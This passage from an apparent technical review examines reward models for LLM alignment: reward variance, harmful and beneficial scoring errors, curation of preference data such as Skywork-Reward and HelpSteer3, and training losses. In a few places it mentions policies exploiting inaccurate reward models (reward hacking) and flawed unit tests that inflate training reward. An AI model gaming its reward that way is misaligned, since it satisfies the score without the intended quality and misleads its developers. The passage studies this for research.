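Some of these weak relationships may come from measuring accuracy on questions that differ from what the final evaluation measures. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment much like that of Malik and colleagues, with the same starting policy and 17 reward models, but using GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, which was closer to the final evaluation, explained more than 60%.

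*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 different LLM judges to grade answers against rubrics, then had three frontier models grade the results. A very weak judge, which agreed poorly with the frontier models, left the smallest model performing well below its starting level. Among stronger judges, agreement did not reliably predict how good the trained model would be. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced some of the best models, but training with Qwen3 8B as the judge left models worse than before.

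Rewards from programmed checks vary in the same way. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, correcting a maths checker's rejections of correct answers raised the policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by more than 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. Removing errors from a reward helps only if they were affecting what the policy learned.

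### How low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why an accurate reward model can give disappointing results. Its scores may have too little reward variance, defined for each prompt as

Var = Σ π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Answers count in proportion to their probability. A reward model can therefore separate excellent answers from terrible ones by a wide margin and still have a low variance, if the policy rarely gives either.

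Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.3 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one of the three wrong, because it scores the worst answer above the middling one. The average scores are 0.503 for A and 0.54 for B, and the variances are

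A: 0.5 × 0.007² + 0.3 × 0.003² + 0.2 × 0.013² = 0.000061

B: 0.5 × 0.36² + 0.3 × 0.44² + 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.134

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. An exact policy-gradient step changes each logit by

learning rate × π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − r̄)

With a learning rate of 1, one step with model B raises the probability of the best answer from 50% to 56.9%, while one step with model A raises it to 50.1%. Training with A would take more than 50 steps to match one step with B, even though A makes no mistakes.

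Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

Var^(−1/3)

where Var is the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. In the example, the variance is about 2,200 times smaller for A, so the minimum time is 13 times longer. The formula is a lower bound, and the actual slowdown can be larger, as it is here.

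The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward. When all the likely answers score close to the average, the gradient is almost zero and the objective is nearly flat around the policy. The proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives, which control how fast it changes, are tiny too.

A reward model can order answers perfectly but space their scores so closely that training becomes arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues show that training can be much faster with an almost completely inaccurate reward model, provided it scores one very good answer much higher than all the others. They prove this for policies with a separate logit for every answer, which real language models don't have. But if training continues for long enough, a policy is more likely to exploit an inaccurate reward model. In best-of-n, where only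 the order matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

The variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to fluent answers and 0 to garbled ones. The variance is 0.25 for a weak policy that garbles half its answers, but only about 0.001 for a strong policy that garbles one in a thousand, so the strong policy can learn almost nothing more from this reward model. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another, which a single leaderboard ranking can't reflect.

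### Whether rescaling the scores solves the problem

In this example, a developer can correct model A's low variance by multiplying its scores. Multiplying scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so a factor of 47 gives model A the same variance as model B. One training step then raises the probability of the best answer to 55.9%, almost as much as with B, and A also puts the other two answers in the right order.

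Razin and colleagues normalise their reward models' scores to a common scale before comparing variances. The remaining differences show how well each model separates this policy's answers relative to its overall range, and multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number can't remove them. If a reward model's scores are tightly bunched on some prompts and widely spread on others, multiplying them all by 47 enlarges the wide gaps too, and these then dominate training. It also weakens the KL penalty, because it has the same effect on the objective as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 47.

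GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation for each prompt. This evens out differences in spread between prompts and can speed up training but, like any rescaling, it also magnifies noise and adds no information to the scores. Suppose model A's scores contained random errors of about 0.02, twice the gap between neighbouring answers. Before rescaling, these errors would hardly move the policy. Afterwards, they would be about 0.94, against real gaps of 0.47, and the policy would learn mostly from noise.

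In experiments with its smallest reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA normalised the scores within each group of answers and then squashed them into the range from −1 to 1 to limit the effect of outliers. This extended stable training from 550 steps to 950 and raised the ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell slightly, from 46.6 to 45.8. In tests on a different policy with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training without this or the other stabilising measures gave equal or slightly better results.

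### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They labeled all the preference pairs with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, which they treated as the ground truth. They then trained five reward models on different mixes of UltraFeedback pairs and on-policy pairs, in which both answers came from the policy they were going to train. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores pushed closer together but kept in the same order, so it was still perfectly accurate.

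| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Each reward model was used to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, policies trained on the learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell. Low variance therefore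 mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while inaccuracy affects how much it can improve.

After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the artificial one, which has perfect accuracy and very low variance, helps make the correlation with accuracy negative. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy can change with the choice of reward models.

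In the table, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy pairs doubled the variance and improved accuracy on the policy's own answers, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by 13 points. A developer who saw only the accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (the last column) would have chosen the model trained without on-policy pairs, which was a poor choice for this policy.

In another experiment, the team trained policies from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but without matching gains in the true reward.

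Other researchers use variance to choose prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, a prompt's reward variance guarantees a minimum expected improvement. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea from pass-or-fail tasks to instruction following scored with rubrics.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance measures how widely the scores spread but does not show which answers are scored wrongly. Shang and colleagues sorted individual errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

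Reward models are known to cause reward hacking when they give a bad answer a very high score. A middling score can also do harm if the policy gives the bad answer often and the score is above the policy's average, because training then makes that answer more common and better ones less common.

An error that gives an answer a score below the policy's average is usually benign, unless the answer is the best one, which the policy needs to learn. Training makes a below-average answer less likely however far below the average its score is. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign, but only for a time. The proof requires a lower initial probability for longer training, so a rare exploit can still matter in a long training run.

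More surprisingly, some errors are beneficial. Giving a mediocre answer a lower score than it deserves can speed up training by stopping the policy from settling on it. In one of the team's simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, and many different bad answers share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula for a policy-gradient step, the changes in the logits are proportional to

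best: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014

mediocre: 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372

Both answers' logits rise, but the mediocre answer's rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, so the best answer's probability falls. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer's advantage has shrunk to about 0.2, and the policy hardly ever samples it.

If a reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer scores above it. The best answer's logit rises, all the others fall, and the policy moves straight towards that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

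The proof assumes one prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features. In a real language model, learning to write a decent answer often helps with writing an excellent one. The team's analysis accounts for this and shows that training need not get stuck on a mediocre answer when it resembles the best one.

A similar problem can appear when developers give partial credit. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, the model could learn only that one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with unequal constraints, though, partial credit succeeded and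 the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither design is always better.

### Measuring accuracy by the harm that errors do

Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify ranking accuracy. Their measure, harm-aware accuracy, doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average score for the prompt. Suppose that average is 1.0, and a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both answers less likely. If the rejected answer scored 1.5, both measures would count an error.

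They tested the measure by training four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually achieved more of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar when a GPT model, rather than the ground-truth reward model, judged the policies' answers.

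The improvement was small, however. Correlations with the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to produce did not consistently help. Harm-aware accuracy takes little compute compared with a training run, since it needs only some sampled answers from the policy and their scores, but it can't yet replace a trial run with the policy that a developer intends to train.

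## Improving reward models through their preference data

A reward model trained with the standard loss learns whatever pattern best predicts the labels, so one way to improve it is to keep the loss and train on better preference pairs. Researchers do this by selecting pairs, correcting their labels, collecting new pairs or changing how much each pair counts. The best-known example is Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward series, whose models appear in many of the tests above and all use the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

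### Selecting from public data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started with about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% came from Magpie, where language models wrote the prompts and answers, and a reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. The team ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers and kept the top 30% of those on maths and on coding, and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so the team lowered the smaller model's scores by hand. Three smaller datasets, including one of polished answers with deliberate errors, brought the total to about 82,000 pairs.

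An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.9% on RewardBench when trained on an older public mixture of 700,000 preference pairs, 91.8% when trained on the team's full set of 378,000 pairs, and 92.5% when trained on the filtered set. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 88.1%, 92.6% and 93.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing different datasets. Filtering removed more than three-quarters of the team's pairs and added about a point.

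The RewardBench team then warned that about 5,000 of the Magpie prompts overlapped with the benchmark, possibly because the Llama model that generated them had trained on the same prompts. The cleaned version, v0.2, leaves out 4,957 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Retraining on it raised both models' RewardBench scores by about half a point, though the scores should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them. But when the team later tested the 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, it scored 64.7% with the cleaned version and 71.8% with the original.

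A high RewardBench score was also a poor guide to the value of the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The model scored 73.6% on RM-Bench when trained on the cleaned Skywork pairs, and 77.3% when trained on an older set of only about 9,000 human-labelled pairs.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 relabelled public data

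For their second series, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these pairs contain prompts or answers that language models wrote, and many of the original labels came from models too. The team uses a small amount of careful human work to decide which of these labels to trust.

The human work takes place in Stage 1, which begins with the 80,000-pair dataset and runs for eight rounds:

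1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and a guideline for choosing between the answers.
2. People check some of the pairs against these guidelines. They have to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, and they may consult other models, but the final decision is theirs. The results are called gold labels.
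3. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, called silver labels, and tests it on the gold pairs.
4. A search finds new pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
5. A group of language models votes on the label of each new pair. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples.

The number of new pairs the search retrieves in step 4 depends on p, the probability the reward model gives to the gold label. If p is 0.5 or less, the search retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a gold pair with p = 0.6 brings in four new pairs and one with p = 0.95 brings in one. Labelling effort therefore goes mostly to the kinds of comparison the reward model finds hard. By contrast, the first Skywork-Reward kept only the adversarial safety pairs that an earlier model already ranked correctly,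 because the full set had damaged its general judgement.

Stage 1 covers about a million pairs. Stage 2 automatically filters the remaining tens of millions, using the best reward model from Stage 1 and a second one trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair is kept if its original label agrees with the second model and with either the first model or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs. In an experimental version, the team also trained on the discarded pairs with their chosen and rejected answers swapped.

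A filter like this could reinforce the reward models' mistakes. To check for this, the team asked people to judge samples of the filtered data. The judges agreed with the labels of 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the swapped pairs. When two of the older Skywork models did the filtering, agreement was 71% and 60%, respectively.

### What made the difference

The team used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test whether more data improved the reward model. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not raise the score above that of the model trained on the seed data alone, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising it. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

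Two further experiments compared labelling methods, using only the first round of Stage 1. The table shows how much each method raised the average benchmark score over that of a model trained on the seed data.

| Experiment | Who labelled, and with what | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Language models alone | 0.1 |
| Source of labels | People | 2.3 |
| Help for human labellers | Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
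| Help for human labellers | Also the description and guideline | 1.1 |
| Help for human labellers | Also search engines and language models | 3.2 |

In the second experiment, people labelling without help added only 0.4 points over language models. This could be noise, because each condition used a different set of pairs, and models trained on these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. Most of the benefit of human labels came when people could check facts and run code. Showing language models similar gold examples also helped, adding 0.9 points over language models working alone.

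The gap grew over the eight rounds. Without human guidance, the procedure reached about 74%, compared with 79% for the human-guided filter and 83% when the team also added pairs with swapped labels. The team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models for all the automatic labelling, so newer models might need less human help.

The choice of base model mattered as well as the data. Trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from several of the labelling steps.

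### Do the gains hold up?

Since the previous best open model averaged 73.8% on the same benchmarks, contamination is an obvious concern. The team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. It later searched the answers as well as the prompts for runs as short as five, had a language model inspect the matches, and found no further contamination, though such searches can miss reworded prompts.

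Other teams' comparisons also put the 8-billion-parameter model at or near the top of RewardBench 2, as described earlier. Outside tests of bias have been less favourable. The model scores a strong 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairings, but the automated search for biases found that it rewarded invented details. Resistance to the style cues in RM-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks other biases.

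Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained two policies with old and new reward models. The table gives each reward model's average score on the seven benchmarks and the resulting policies' average scores on four chat tests.

| Reward model | Reward-model benchmarks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
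| Skywork-Reward 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Both policies improved with each more accurate reward model, and the least accurate one made the Llama policy worse than it was before training. This is some of the clearest evidence that better preference data can lead to a better policy. The result differs from the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, perhaps because all four reward models score above the range it covered. However, the training prompts came from Skywork AI's own preference data, which may have favoured its newer models, and LLM judges graded the chat tests.

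### Which preferences improve with scale

Despite the failure of 12 million uncurated pairs, large quantities of preference data can be useful without careful labelling. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldPM* that this depends on where the labels come from and what the reward model has to judge. They used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each question, they sampled two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as the preferred one. This gave them 15 million pairs with no further labelling, which they used to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

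The results fell into three groups:

- **Spotting flawed answers.** On tests with planted errors or well-written but irrelevant answers, the loss followed a power law at every model size, falling by a roughly constant percentage each time the data doubled.
- **Recognising correct answers.** On six tests of coding, maths, knowledge and instruction following, the smallest model didn't improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.
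- **Predicting subjective choices.** On votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings and GPT-4's preferences, more data did not help at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

Style partly explains the subjective results. Early in training, the reward model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose steadily with more data. The model had first learned the easy rule of preferring longer answers, and needed many more examples to learn when that rule fails. By then it relied less on length than some of the judges and voters in the tests did, which lowered its scores. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but adding data still didn't help.

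The choice of judge also affects how much data seems useful. The team used the reward models to select the best of 256 answers. On AlpacaEval, whose judge favours long answers, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness, performance kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

WorldPM's votes were useful without curation, while Skywork's public pairs were not. One likely reason is that the votes come from many people, some of whom have tried the answers, whereas much of the Skywork pool repeats the judgement of a few language models. The source of human votes also matters. Training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange gave 72.5% on RM-Bench, compared with about 61% for the same number from either Reddit or Quora. The two projects also used different measures: WorldPM's clearest gains were in loss on particular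 kinds of test, while Skywork reported average accuracy.

Forum votes can also prepare a reward model for training on better labels. When the team trained on about 7,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from the 7-billion-parameter WorldPM instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy on a test of flawed answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 83.4% to 85.7%. Large amounts of cheap data are therefore most useful when a team has few good labels.

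### Labels from specialists

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference instead uses a small dataset with better labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in any other language they worked in. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", and could mark both as invalid. They could search the internet but, unlike Skywork's labellers, could not use language models.

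The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 out of a possible 1. Some of that agreement comes from the selection, so the figure measures how consistent the final labels are rather than how often specialists agree.

On the same 70-billion-parameter base model, the new data beat all three older datasets the team tried. A reward model trained on the English-language and multilingual parts together scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower than models trained on either alone. The English-language model scored 79.9% and 73.7%, and the multilingual model scored 82.4% and 69.4%. Training only on the code comparisons did not produce a good judge of code in the benchmarks, which count only whether a program is correct. The labellers had also considered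 comments and coding style, as instructed.

The team then trained the same policy with three reward models, including an older one from NVIDIA.

| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

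The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. It was also the least affected by length and formatting, which may have been a disadvantage when an LLM judge graded the results. Another possible cause is that the team trained each policy on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so the multilingual run used different questions from those in Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Either way, better labels helped most when the data resembled the test task.

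### Synthesising and reweighting pairs

Collecting labels is slow, so some researchers try to get more out of the preference pairs they already have. One method synthesises preference data in latent space by generating hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes from text, instead of the text itself. The last layer of a reward model takes only a hidden state as input, so a new training pair needs only two of them. A small generator can learn from the hidden states of real chosen and rejected answers and produce similar ones, which takes far less compute than having a language model write and judge new answers.

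The simplest version adds random noise to the hidden states of a real pair and keeps the label. If the noise has variance s² in every direction and is independent for the two answers, the average Bradley-Terry loss rises by about

p(1 − p) × s² × ‖w‖²

where p is the predicted probability of the labelled choice and ‖w‖ is the length of the last layer's vector of weights. The noise therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is strongest for pairs the model finds close. This can reduce overfitting when there are few pairs, but it adds no information about what people prefer. A learned generator can stay closer to the hidden states of real answers, but its labels still come from the original pairs, and nobody can read a synthetic hidden state to check whether its label is right.

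Another approach keeps every pair and changes how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, tried this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained on the cleaned Skywork data, aiming to reduce the model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers.

The method starts by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model's weights, all of which fit the training data well. For each version it records the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard pairings of RM-Bench. If versions with a low loss on some training pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard pairings, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on them. The measure of this effect is called a susceptibility:

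susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative susceptibility means that giving a pair more weight lowers the benchmark loss. The researchers used the susceptibilities of about 74,500 pairs to find the smallest change in the pairs' weights that would raise the loss on easy pairings and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. They then retrained the model from scratch.

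Accuracy on hard pairings rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on normal pairings, where both answers have the same style, fell by 1.5 points, and the overall score hardly changed. The reward model became much less sensitive to style but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This could still help in training, because a policy would gain less by padding its answers, but the researchers did not train a policy to test this.

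The new weights also reduced accuracy on the easy pairings from 96.3% to 52.2% for requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people should prefer a full answer to a short refusal. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to about a quarter, partly because the chosen answers were longer. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the loss and kept the improvement on hard pairings. Working on the data has the advantage that researchers can find the pairs responsible for a fault, which is much harder to locate in a network's parameters.

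Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, some of NVIDIA's most powerful. Teams can reuse the resulting weights on related models. The weights raised accuracy on hard pairings by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. RM-Bench served as both the target and the main test, so the results don't show whether the method removes biases outside that benchmark.

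### Cost, licences and whose preferences count

Skywork AI's human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. In total, they produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for about $8,000 to $80,000, excluding the cost of running the language models. HelpSteer3 needed at least 121,000 judgements for its 40,476 pairs, from people with scarcer skills. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a team with $50,000 could spend half on 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each. The rest could go on guided language-model labels at about 5 cents per pair and automatic filtering at about 1 cent per pair.

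Licences can rule out an otherwise suitable dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of preferences labelled by GPT-4. They therefore took answers only from models whose licences or contracts allowed it, replaced ChatGPT's turns earlier in the conversations, and released the dataset under a licence that permits commercial use. Skywork AI used only public pairs whose terms allow redistribution, but its automatic labellers included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company would also need to check those providers' terms.

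The quality controls also affect whose preferences a reward model learns. Skywork's labellers prioritised objective and uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. More than 95% of the pairs are in English. HelpSteer3 drew on a far wider group of people but removed the comparisons on which they disagreed most. Both choices make labels more consistent but leave out many cases in which reasonable people want different things. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork's guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences.

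Their tests of existing public datasets show how much it can matter whose preferences a reward model is trained on. A model trained only on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena predicted other Arena votes with 69.4% accuracy, higher than a model trained on any other public dataset they tested. But it scored 58.4% on RM-Bench, where the correct answer often has the plainer style.

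## Improving reward models through the training objective

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the labeller's choice between the two answers in each preference pair. Researchers who work on the training objective argue that this discards or distorts much of what labellers know. A labeller may find the chosen answer far better or barely better, and may like its accuracy but not its tone. Another labeller may choose differently. The proposed remedies change the loss function, the form of the model's output, or what the model learns before it is trained on preferences, and most target one fault each.

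### Strength of preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They coded these strengths as m = 1, 2 and 3 and tried two ways of adding m to the loss. In both formulas, the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

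scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

The margin loss becomes small only when the gap between the two scores exceeds m. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the scores apart when the gap is 1.5.

| Label | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
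| Better (m = 2) | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both gave 91.5% and the scaled loss gave 92.7%. The margin loss may not have helped because it ties each annotator label to a fixed reward gap, about 3 or more for "much better". In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), however, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on role-play tests from 66.3% to 67.9%.

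Another option is a soft target, which replaces the label "chosen" with a probability t:

loss = −t × log σ(gap) − (1 − t) × log(1 − σ(gap))

This loss is lowest when the gap equals log(t / (1 − t)), which is 0.41 for t = 0.6 and 2.9 for t = 0.95. With an ordinary label, t is 1 and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested whether it matters which pair receives which target. They trained a small model on 99,926 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and four recent variants of it. Each objective used targets estimated for the individual pairs, then the same targets shuffled among the pairs. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average gap on new pairs was 90% as wide as with ordinary labels when the targets were matched to their pairs, and 82% when they were shuffled. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.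 Matched targets produced wider gaps than shuffled ones under all five objectives.

The effect on biases was less consistent. Lin and colleagues also gave every pair in a group the same average target and measured how much edits to an answer's length, sentiment or agreement with the user changed the scores. Compared with the matching targets, the uniform targets made the scores less sensitive to these edits under the Bradley-Terry loss but more sensitive under a variant called NormBT. An objective can therefore change the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning uses, without visibly changing accuracy.

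### Whether correct order is enough

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each labeller judges an answer's quality with some personal error, and that the difference between the errors on two answers follows a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model.

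The classical theory also assumes many comparisons per item. In Chatbot Arena, 130 language models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can still recover the true reward, up to a constant, if there are enough comparisons overall and the reward function is smooth enough.

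They then argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model at all. To pick the best answer, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. An ordinary classifier can achieve this by predicting separately whether each answer was chosen or rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen)) − log(1 − σ(r(rejected)))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer scores 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.20 and the classifier's loss is 1.10, mainly because the rejected answer has a positive score. Subtracting 1.25 from both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but lowers the classifier's loss to 0.77. The classifier therefore learns a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary.

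Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs. They took labels from an existing reward model, added errors, and used them to train small networks or decision trees on fixed numerical representations of the answers. They then measured how much best-of-500 sampling with the new models raised the existing model's score. Classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew with the share of wrong labels, except that Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

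The same classification loss did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry loss in *Skywork-Reward*, where Liu and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The model scored 87.6% on RewardBench with the classification loss and 93.8% with Bradley-Terry. Their carefully selected pairs presumably contained few wrong labels, which would favour Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues also trained the whole network, so the two experiments differ in more than label noise.

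The argument that only the order of scores matters holds for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a second gives them the cubes of these scores, 1, 8 and 27. Best-of-n picks the same answer with either model. With GRPO, the middle answer's score is exactly average under the first model, so that answer has no effect on the policy. Under the second model, its score of 8 is below the average of 12, so training makes it less likely. Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance also suggest that more than the order matters.

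### Circular preferences

Some preferences have no consistent order. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three majority preferences. A Bradley-Terry model does best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true two-thirds.

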